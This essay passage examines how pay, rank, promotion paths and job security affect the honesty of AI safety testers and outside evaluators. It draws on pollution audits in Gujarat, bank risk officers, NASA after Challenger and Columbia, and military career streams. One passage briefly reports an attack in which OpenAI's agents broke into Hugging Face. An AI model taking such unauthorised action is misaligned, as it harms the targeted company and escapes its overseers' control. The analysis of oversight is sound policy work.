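Employers can try to reward staff for foreseeing failures rather than for the number of flaws they find. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people whose work involved the possible harms of AI systems. One had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if they warned of a failure and it later happened.

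Paying staff only for warnings that come true discourages them from inventing hazards, but it rewards warnings that the company ignores. An employee whose warning leads engineers to fix the problem gets nothing, because the failure never happens. She may also gain by submitting a long list of vague warnings, since one of them may come true. A bonus for warnings that engineers confirm and act on would reward her for helping to prevent failures, but it would also give engineers some power over her pay.

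Martelaro and colleagues also heard that some organisations had avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make the organisation liable. A tester's bonus would do little good in such a company if managers never gave her time to look for hazards.

### Bounties for private regulators

Bounties have a further weakness when the company being tested can see how thorough the tester is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this in *Both Eyes Open* with a mathematical model of "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one.

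Each regulator in the model chooses whether to pay for good tools and staff. In the main example, a careful regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one has no chance. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to work safely or save time by skipping precautions.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fail to catch unsafe behaviour. If careful work costs 1 unit more than careless work and the government pays 1.2 units, a regulator earns the following when companies adjust their behaviour to match its effort.

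| Regulator's choice | Companies' response | Profit with a bounty | Profit with a vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Work safely | −1 | +0.2 |
| Careless | Take risks | 0 | 0 |

A careful regulator earns no bounty because it has deterred companies from taking risks. It therefore does better by becoming careless, and the companies go back to taking risks. With a vigilant incentive, the government pays the regulator for deterrence, so being careful is worthwhile. If careless regulators catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful work.

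Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whichever of their peers were doing best. They focused on cases where society would want companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. With bounties, almost no regulators invested in careful work and companies remained unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and more companies worked safely, although some regulators became complacent. Vigilant incentives also made some companies more cautious than necessary when risks were low.

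The results follow from these assumptions and are not evidence from real regulators. The case against bounties depends on companies noticing how thorough the regulator is and changing their behaviour. A lab's product team could often tell how hard its own testers were looking, but a company hiding a dangerous shortcut might misjudge an outside regulator's thoroughness, and the regulator could then find the shortcut and collect a bounty. The government also can't take money back unless it discovers some of what regulators miss.

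A lab could copy the vigilant incentive by withholding part of a tester's salary for a year and keeping it if someone else found a fault she should have caught. But she would then have a reason to report every slight doubt as a serious danger, and to play down any fault she discovered after approving a model. The simulated regulators never make false accusations, so the simulations do not test how much harm such excessive caution would do.

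### The Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on paying overseers to tell the truth comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order has required factories with high pollution potential to file an annual audit. An audit firm visits the factory in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the ordinary system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

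Many auditors were evidently not doing the work. Factories that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half the factories in the new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

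- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

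Unlike with a bounty, an auditor receiving accuracy payments could earn as much for truthfully reporting a clean factory as a dirty one. The payments also largely avoided the multitask problem, since measuring pollution was the main part of the job.

The researchers had the colleges check a sample of those factories near the end of the second year to find out how honest auditors were under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of factories met the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

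The new system reduced false reports of this kind by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system, so the improvement was not just the result of more honest firms joining it. But some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' measurements.

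Factories also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The fall in water pollution was fairly clear, but the fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

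Nearly all of the average fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the Board punished violations. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system also raise the estimate. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11.

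### Which changes made auditors more honest

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues judged that 473 factories were too few to test each change separately. They also expected some changes to fail if made alone. Auditors still have a reason to be known as lenient if factories choose them, even when someone repeats their measurements. And an auditor who receives a higher fee can still invent results if nobody checks the readings.

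When accuracy pay began in the experiment's second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. This suggests that the payments mattered. But they began everywhere in the new system at once, so something else that happened at the same time might explain part of the rise.

The repeat measurements may also have had a separate effect. After the colleges checked a factory under the old system, its audit firm reported more accurately on other factories in that system, presumably because it had learned that checks were possible. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. A lab that copied only one of the changes, such as paying evaluators from a central pool, could not count on anything close to an 80 percent fall in misleading reports.

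AI evaluations would also be harder to check, because two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. One way to test evaluators against a known answer would be to hide a dangerous behaviour in a copy of a model and see whether they find it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman that proposes a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Such tests would expose an evaluator who was not really looking, though one who can find planted behaviours may still miss natural ones.

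Random assignment would also need adjusting. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and those that can need time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

### What bank pay rules would require of a lab

Banks have long employed people in control functions, such as risk management, compliance and internal audit, to check colleagues who bring in far more revenue. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) set an international standard for control staff's pay. The Forum, which brought together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, soon became the Financial Stability Board. According to the Board's page on *Compensation Practices*, the principles apply to all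 significant financial institutions.

The rule requires that control staff's pay be "independent of the business areas they oversee" and match the importance of their role. The Forum explained that staff lose their independence if their pay depends heavily on short-term results. But if the pay is too low, the bank may attract people who are not good enough for the job, and colleagues may not respect control staff's authority. People in the business areas should have no influence over what control staff earn.

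European law's provisions on *Prudential Supervision* make the rule more specific by tying control staff's pay to the objectives of their own function, regardless of the results of the business they control. The bank's pay committee, or its governing body if it has no such committee, directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers.

At a frontier lab, the rule would stop the head of a product from deciding the bonus of anyone who tests it. Testers could earn a bonus for the quality of their tests, but not for meeting a launch date or the product's sales. The board would set the pay of the head of safety testing. The lab would also have to pay testers enough to attract people who could argue on equal terms with the engineers who built the model.

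The rule does not clearly ban equity. The Forum wanted the mix of cash and shares to depend on an employee's role, and it wanted bonuses in general to reflect the performance of the whole firm. In a large bank, a risk officer who oversees one trading desk can own the bank's shares without much conflict, because that desk has little effect on the share price. At a lab that earns most of its money from one family of models, the share price depends heavily on the product an evaluator tests, so making her pay truly independent of that product would mean giving her few or no shares. The problem is milder at Google DeepMind, because Google's parent company also earns money from advertising and many other businesses.

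The principles are an agreed standard and do not prove that such pay makes overseers more honest. The Forum doubted that banks would keep to better practices voluntarily, because any bank that acted alone would find it harder to compete for staff. A lab that stopped giving testers shares could likewise lose some of them to a rival, which is a reason for labs to adopt such a rule together or for governments to require it.

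### Who chooses, pays and dismisses outside evaluators

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see far more than outsiders who test a nearly finished model for a few days, but their independence would still depend on who chooses them, who pays them and who can remove them.

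A lab that chooses its own evaluators can, without breaking any rule, favour people known to accommodate its deadlines. Evaluators who hope for more work will notice which competitors are rehired, which gives them a reason to be accommodating too. Having another body choose the evaluators would prevent this. If a lab needs to reject someone because of a security risk or a conflict of interest, it could give its reasons to that body, which would pick a replacement.

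Payment by the lab creates a similar pressure, even when the fee does not depend on the result. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. An evaluator on METR's payroll could avoid this problem, but donors would have to fund her position.

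The power to dismiss evaluators may matter even more than the power to pay them. A lab that doesn't pay an evaluator can still end her access to its offices and computers. If she expects to lose access after one damaging report, she may withhold criticism until she finds a more serious problem. Her agreement with the lab could give her a fixed term of perhaps two years, let only an outside body end it early, and require that body to publish its reasons.

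Working closely with a lab's staff could also bias an evaluator who has nothing to gain financially. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others hold that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests, a view Duflo and colleagues discuss. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome some of this bias. But those auditors visited a factory for about three days a year, while an embedded evaluator might spend time with the developers every day.

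The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system much closer to Gujarat's. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors. Because these companies would no longer pick their own auditors, an auditing firm would not need to please any particular company to get its next job.

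| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How the tested company can still apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Hire a more lenient auditor |
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Offer a bribe |
| Apollo | The developer | The developer | Withdraw access and future fees |
| METR | Agreement with the developer | Mainly donors | Withdraw access |
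| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers' fees | Refuse to opt in |

After the experiment, in 2015, Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors to factories, which pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. The clearinghouse would similarly have companies pay for audits without choosing the auditor. However, the experiment does not show how well audits work when companies fund them this way, because its central pool used money that the researchers had raised.

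The clearinghouse's main weakness is that companies could choose whether to pay for it. A developer that expected bad results could stay out. If the clearinghouse depended on a few large developers for its income, it would also have a reason to keep them happy. In Gujarat, about 30 percent of the factories in the study filed no audit report in a given year, even though audits were compulsory and the state could close a factory that failed to file. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the dirtiest factories were among those that didn't file. Congress could reduce this weakness in the clearinghouse by making both audits and fees compulsory for the largest developers.

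Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes paying assessors from a shared fund and requiring them to have good security and a record of testing models. It suggests that an independent organisation run the fund, as the Meridian Institute did for the AI Safety Fund. A shared fund makes an assessor less dependent on any one developer. But if developers can choose among the approved assessors, they can still look for a lenient one.

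The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. It therefore wants private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so officials who wanted a favourable report on a company could pressure whoever assigns the auditors. Assigning auditors by random draw, and publishing the rules and results of the draw, would make that harder.

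## Rank, promotion and job security for safety staff

A safety tester's honest report achieves little if the people running the launch can ignore it. Whether they can ignore it depends partly on her rank, which combines authority and standing. Authority is what the rules let her do, such as hold up a release, demand records or take a dispute to the board. Standing is how seriously colleagues take her when the rules don't settle the matter.

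A high salary may improve a safety tester's standing, but it does not give her authority. Of two testers who each earn $300,000, one might be able to stop a launch until a board committee has heard her case, while the other can only write to the product manager who wants to launch.

### Promotion for people who do not want to manage

In most companies, engineers gain pay and rank by managing other people. Someone good at finding faults in AI models may therefore have to give up that work to get ahead, and may manage badly. Many companies try to prevent this with a dual ladder, which has one promotion path for managers and a parallel one for technical specialists. The system promises specialists the same status and rewards as managers at the matching level. *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1990) reported that companies had used dual ladders for more than forty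 years.

The case for the dual ladder assumes that specialists want to climb it. Allen and Katz (1986) tested this by surveying nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations. According to *Dual Ladder Delusion*, a blog post about the study (Delay, 2006), respondents rated three possible careers from 1 to 7: promotion up the technical ladder, promotion up the managerial ladder, and the chance to work on the projects that most interested them, whether or not it led to promotion. Interesting projects came first for 45.8 percent, the managerial ladder for 32.6 percent and the technical ladder for 21.6 percent.

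*Delay* gives a sample of 2,157, which is larger than the one in the study's own abstract, but the pattern doesn't seem to depend on which figure is right. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare that cite Allen and Katz give a split of 48, 32 and 20 percent across ten organisations.

Older engineers were much more likely to prefer interesting projects. This could have been only a difference between generations, so Allen and Katz questioned 84 of the same people again nine years later for *The treble ladder revisited* (1991). Their preferences had shifted in the direction expected from the first survey, which suggests that people lose interest in promotion as they age. In *Age, education and the technical ladder* (1992), a study of about 2,500 staff, Allen and Katz report that preferences changed with age very differently for people with and without doctorates. The overall percentages may therefore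 be a poor guide to a safety team full of PhDs.

The question probably favoured projects, because it described them as "challenging and exciting" and did not ask how much pay or status people would give up to work on them. People who have been passed over for promotion may also say that they never cared about it.

Even so, the survey is a reason for employers to doubt that new senior titles will keep good testers. Letting testers choose what to investigate might work better, and it would suit people like the biologists in Stern's study, who accepted lower pay for freedom to publish. But Allen and Katz asked engineers what they wanted for themselves, and a tester who is happy without a promotion may still need a higher rank to get a vice president to listen to her.

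### Technical rank without power

The most common complaint about dual ladders is that the technical side has less power. As Katz and colleagues explain, a promoted manager usually gets more staff and more influence, while a promoted specialist gets more freedom to choose her own work but often loses influence. Companies also use technical promotions to console failed managers and reward loyalty, so a senior technical title stops being a sign of skill.

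A lack of power harms testers more than it harms most specialists, because a tester's findings usually make work for someone else, who may prefer not to hear about them. A chemist with no influence, by contrast, can still discover a compound that the company will want to sell.

Katz and colleagues followed the technical staff of one large research and engineering facility for five years. At the start, they recorded whom each of 345 people talked to about work on one day a week for 15 weeks. They focused on "gatekeepers", people with unusually many contacts both in their own department and among outside professionals. All but one of the supervisors who were gatekeepers later moved up the management ladder. Among engineers aged 27 to 35, 41 percent of those who had worked for a gatekeeper became managers, compared with 15 percent of the others.

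Among specialists on the technical ladder, those who talked more often with departments such as marketing, manufacturing and finance tended to get higher ratings from managers for their technical work five years later (a correlation of 0.66). This result comes from only 18 people at one facility, and better engineers may simply have had more reason to talk to other departments. If such contact does help, a lab that keeps testers apart from product staff protects their impartiality but may also leave them without the contacts they need to get a finding taken seriously.

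### Powerful risk officers and safer banks

Banks provide the best measurements of whether the standing of oversight staff matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 74 large American bank groups. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and if the officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had worked in banking.

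Banks with high scores in 2006 had bought fewer of the risky mortgage securities that caused the financial crisis, and fewer of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with a 0.62 standard deviation fall in its tail risk, or how badly its shares did on the stock market's worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli found a similar result in a 2012 version covering 1995 to 2010, and published the final article in 2013.

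Because Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, permanent differences between cautious and reckless banks cannot explain the result, but changes in a bank's caution could. For example, a new chief executive who fears a crash might promote the risk officer and sell the risky mortgages in the same year, and would have sold the mortgages even without the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli raise this problem and try to correct for it using each bank's history. The correction requires assumptions about how past risk affects present risk, and statistical tests can support those assumptions but not prove them.

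A second measure of a risk manager's power is her share of the total pay of the company's five best-paid executives. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, used it to study subprime mortgages that lenders sold to investors, which left the lenders with little reason to check whether borrowers could repay. Ellul and Yerramilli report that borrowers defaulted less often on loans from companies where the risk manager's share was larger.

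A risk manager's share of executive pay can change even if her own position does not. If she earns $1 million and the other four executives earn $19 million between them, her share is 5 percent. If the company halves the others' pay, her share rises to about 9.5 percent. Smaller bonuses might also make the other executives less eager to lend to people who cannot repay, so the fall in defaults could be due to the bonuses but be credited to the risk manager.

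The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a harder test of risk officers, because it required American banks with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint one. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to create the post with banks that already had it and with banks just too small for the rule. They found no significant effect on risk. One of their methods gave weak evidence that risk-taking rose after the new officers were appointed. They mention other research that found the same for derivatives and explained it by "moral licensing", the idea that people behave less carefully once they feel they have done the responsible thing.

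These results don't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer, not how much power the officer had, and a bank that resents the rule can appoint someone whom everyone ignores. Their estimates also apply mainly to banks near the size limits. Still, the studies together give little support to the idea that legally requiring each lab to appoint a chief safety officer would make labs safer. Giving the officer real authority might help, but no one has yet tested this by randomly assigning authority to risk officers.

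### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

NASA raised the rank of its safety staff twice, each time after losing a space shuttle. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its boosters. All seven crew members died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching. NASA managers objected, and a senior Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had about as high a technical rank as the company could give, but he still changed his advice under pressure from his boss.

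The presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, described NASA's safety staffing in a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program". It found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the launch the night before. Two NASA centres had put their safety offices under the managers whose work those offices were supposed to check. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth of his time on its safety.

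NASA followed the commission's advice and set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. Shuttles then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had damaged its wing during launch, killing another seven people.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety office had rank but too little authority. Its head set policy and gave advice but did not run the shuttle programme's safety work, and most of the safety staff in the programme depended on it for funding. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam while Columbia was still in orbit, but they accepted the conclusion that the foam was not dangerous when they should have questioned it.

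This time NASA changed safety staff's careers as well as their reporting lines. It created an engineering and safety centre with its own budget, so specialists could examine problems in any programme without asking that programme for money. It later appointed Technical Fellows, senior experts in fields such as propulsion and materials, who hold close to the highest rank on a technical career track. NASA also gave certain engineers and safety officers "technical authority", the right to object formally to a decision and to appeal as far as the administrator.

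Two of the most senior people with this authority soon used it. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objection on the record but did not try to stop the launch, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. Unlike Lund, who had changed his advice under pressure in 1986, Scolese and O'Connor held to theirs, and their careers did not suffer. O'Connor kept his post for years afterwards, and Scolese became NASA's third most senior official in 2007. But both men were at the top of the agency, and a junior engineer's job might not have been as secure.

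The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the reforms made it safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle, but it had lost two in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68 percent chance of completing 22 more without an accident even if nothing had improved. NASA had also flown 87 safe missions after the first reforms before losing the second shuttle, so a run of safe flights is weak evidence that reforms worked. It also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, and these changes may have mattered more than the rank of safety staff.

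Allan McDonald's experience shows why rank alone may not be enough to protect people who work outside NASA. McDonald was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site and refused to sign the approval for Challenger's launch. After he told the presidential commission about the engineers' objections, Thiokol took away most of his responsibilities. It reinstated him only under pressure from the commission and Congress, and then put him in charge of redesigning the joint that had failed. Few testers who embarrass their employer can count on that kind of support.

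### The standing of safety teams in frontier labs

A safety researcher's rank is hard to judge from outside a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the title "member of technical staff" for people of very different seniority. Outsiders can see some of the authority held at the top. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases over safety concerns, and Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, responsible for carrying out its safety policy. Giving the job to a founder makes it harder for a product manager to ignore the policy, but it also means the person applying it has a founder's stake in the company.

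In September 2026, Reuters reported testimony from lab staff that colleagues who build new systems are celebrated more than those who urge caution. A lab could reduce this difference by changing its promotion criteria, for instance to count a well-supported case for delay as equal to a successful launch. It would have to judge the quality of the case when the tester made it, because nobody can observe an accident that a delay prevented.

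OpenAI's Superalignment team had unusually high standing for a safety team. When OpenAI announced it in July 2023, its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike said publicly that his researchers had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

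OpenAI closed two more teams in the next two years. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI, in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In early 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a small group that explained and promoted the company's mission, and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

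A team's work may continue after the team is closed. OpenAI moved many of the researchers to other teams. Fast-growing companies also reorganise their product teams, and nobody has published a comparison between these and safety teams, so three closures do not show that safety teams are less secure.

The change can still damage a career. A safety team usually has a leader who understands the work and can argue for the team's researchers when the company decides on promotions. If the lab moves a researcher to a product team, her new manager may judge her by how much she helped the product. Katz and colleagues' results suggest how much a supervisor could matter. At the facility they studied, 42 percent of the engineers whose supervisor rose on the technical ladder later did so themselves, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those whose supervisor became a manager, was not promoted or left.

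### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an attack in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records of the attack.

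OpenAI said the three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Wang said the company had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and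 had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, possibly for legal reasons. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, and Wang's explanation does not make clear whether she read messages she should not have. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often critical of OpenAI, thinks most outside commentators believed the researchers because of the company's past conduct. That conduct includes the 2024 exit terms, under which departing staff risked losing their shares if they criticised the company.

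Even if OpenAI was entirely right and all three had shared secrets they should not have, their remaining colleagues will respond to what they can see. A tester who knows only that three people who worked closely on safety lost their jobs, and that one of them was the main contact for METR, may protect herself by telling METR as little as possible, since she has to guess what the rule is. This could make the embedded evaluators that OpenAI promised in September less effective, because they depend on staff to explain what they are looking at.

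The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations. Written rules would be more useful than agreement alone, especially if they specified which records a tester may show an evaluator and who can give permission when the tester is unsure.

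### What a promotion path is worth in an insecure job

A promotion is worth less to someone who may lose her job before she gets it. If she has a probability *p* of earning a promotion after *n* years, a probability *s* of keeping her post each year, and the promotion is worth *G* to her, then the expected value of the path is

*p × sⁿ × G*

Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety employee who stays for three years has a 60 percent chance of a promotion worth $200,000. If her job is certain to last, the promotion has an expected value of $120,000. If there is a 25 percent chance each year that the company closes her team or dismisses her, she has only a 42 percent chance of still being there after three years, and the expected value falls to about $51,000. A lab with a record of closing safety teams would have to offer larger promotions or higher pay to be as attractive as a lab where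 safety jobs are secure.

Her reports may also affect her job security. Suppose she normally has a 95 percent chance each year of keeping her job, and a damaging report would cut this to 80 percent in the first year. Writing the report would then lower the value of her promotion path from about $103,000 to $87,000. If the lab doubles the value of the promotion, it also doubles this loss. A better career path can therefore make testers more cautious about what they report, just as unvested shares can, unless the employer also protects their jobs.

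The loss is smaller for people who can easily find other work. Leike moved to a similar job at a rival within weeks. A less well-known tester might spend months looking. A tester on an American H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

Under European banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without the approval of its supervisory board. An AI lab could apply the same rule to anyone who signs off safety tests, and give them written reasons for any dismissal. The board could still approve a bad decision, but a product executive could no longer make it alone. Some armed forces also require that specialists be promoted at least as often as a comparison group, though such a rule does little for someone whose job has been cut.

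Since January 2026, California law has barred frontier AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of serious AI incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, so a tester who takes the same concern to METR first may have no claim under it.

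### Staff acting together

Employees are harder to dismiss when they speak out in large numbers. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in the most advanced AI development. Wang, who signed it, put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab staff. No company could dismiss so many people without damaging its own research, and each signatory could point to hundreds of colleagues who had said the same.

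The dismissals tested how far that protection extends. Wang had helped shape the campaign and coined its term "pacing", but nobody has shown that this was why she lost her job. After the dismissals, she, Korbak and Balesni sent a narrower set of demands to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and then published them. They asked the company to circulate their letter to its staff, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

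An open letter is easier to organise than protection for a tester with a specific complaint. Hundreds of people can agree that AI development should slow down, but perhaps only three know that a particular model failed a test, and confidentiality rules may stop them from telling anyone else. Staff could instead bargain collectively for general rules, such as a right to written reasons and an outside hearing before dismissal. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it does not cover supervisors and may not cover demands for safer products. Dismissal procedures are working conditions, so staff would have a stronger legal position if they bargained over those procedures than over when to release a model.

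## Separate career streams in the armed forces

US law bars soldiers from bargaining collectively over their working conditions, and an officer cannot take her rank to another army. An officer who tests AI therefore depends on promotion rules even more than a tester at a lab does. If those rules favour people who command troops or fly missions, an officer who spends a few years testing software may miss her next promotion and eventually lose her job.

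Armed forces can protect officers who work in testing by making it a designated career stream, a formally separate occupation with its own entry, training, posts and promotion rules. Military doctors and lawyers have long had such streams. Since the 1980s, the US Congress and the services have used some or all of these tools for officers who work across the services, buy weapons, specialise in foreign regions or conduct cyber operations.

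### What a stream adds to a skill code, a bonus or a posting

In 2021 the US Air Force planned to test its members' programming skills and give those who passed a two-digit code recording the skill, according to *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Such a code helps commanders find programmers, but it does not require the Air Force to give them programming work or set out how promotion boards should judge the time they spend on it.

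Bonuses such as those for aviation and nuclear personnel give people a reason to stay but don't change their chances of promotion. Someone may collect a bonus for several years and then have to leave because a promotion board has passed her over.

Service members can do specialist work on a temporary posting. The Marine Corps chose seven people for two AI fellowships in December 2025 (*2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2025) and three more in June 2026 (*FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results*, 2026). A fellowship does not change a Marine's occupation, so the next job may have nothing to do with AI. An Army programme sent soldiers to Carnegie Mellon University to study data science, but Gehlhaus and colleagues found it unclear whether graduates would keep using their training after their first assignment.

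A stream, by contrast, determines which jobs she can expect over 20 years, and sometimes whom she has to compete with for promotion.

### Why promotion boards can end a specialist's career

Armed forces promote almost entirely from within. A technology company that needs a senior tester can hire one from a competitor, but an army that needs a colonel usually has to start with a lieutenant and wait about 20 years. An army that drives out its young specialists cannot easily replace them later.

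Under a system set up by a 1980 law, American captains and majors must also usually leave if a promotion board passes them over twice, although the services can let some stay. Under the guidelines that accompanied the law, about 80 percent of eligible captains become majors, 70 percent of majors become lieutenant colonels and 50 percent of lieutenant colonels become colonels. A captain with average prospects at every stage therefore has a 28 percent chance of becoming a colonel (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5). If specialist work cut her chances at the three stages to, hypothetically, 60, 50 and 30 percent, her chance of becoming a colonel would fall to 9 percent.

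The board members are senior officers, and when a board covers many occupations, most of them come from the main combat branches. They read many files quickly. They know from experience what a good year running a battalion's operations looks like, but even those who are not hostile to specialists may not know whether finding a flaw in a targeting model was difficult.

Officers told Gehlhaus and colleagues that experience of warfighting was necessary for promotion. Officers also change jobs every two or three years by design, moving between operational units, schools and headquarters, so they have little time to build technical skill except on their own initiative. The researchers interviewed 31 people across the services and the defence secretary's office, only one of them from the Space Force. They warned that the group was not representative, but their account fits the formal rules.

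American law gives the services two main ways to correct this. A service can put specialists in a separate "competitive category", so that they compete only with each other, as military lawyers do. It can also keep them in the general competition and tell the board how many officers with a particular skill the service needs.

### Joint duty and promotion parity

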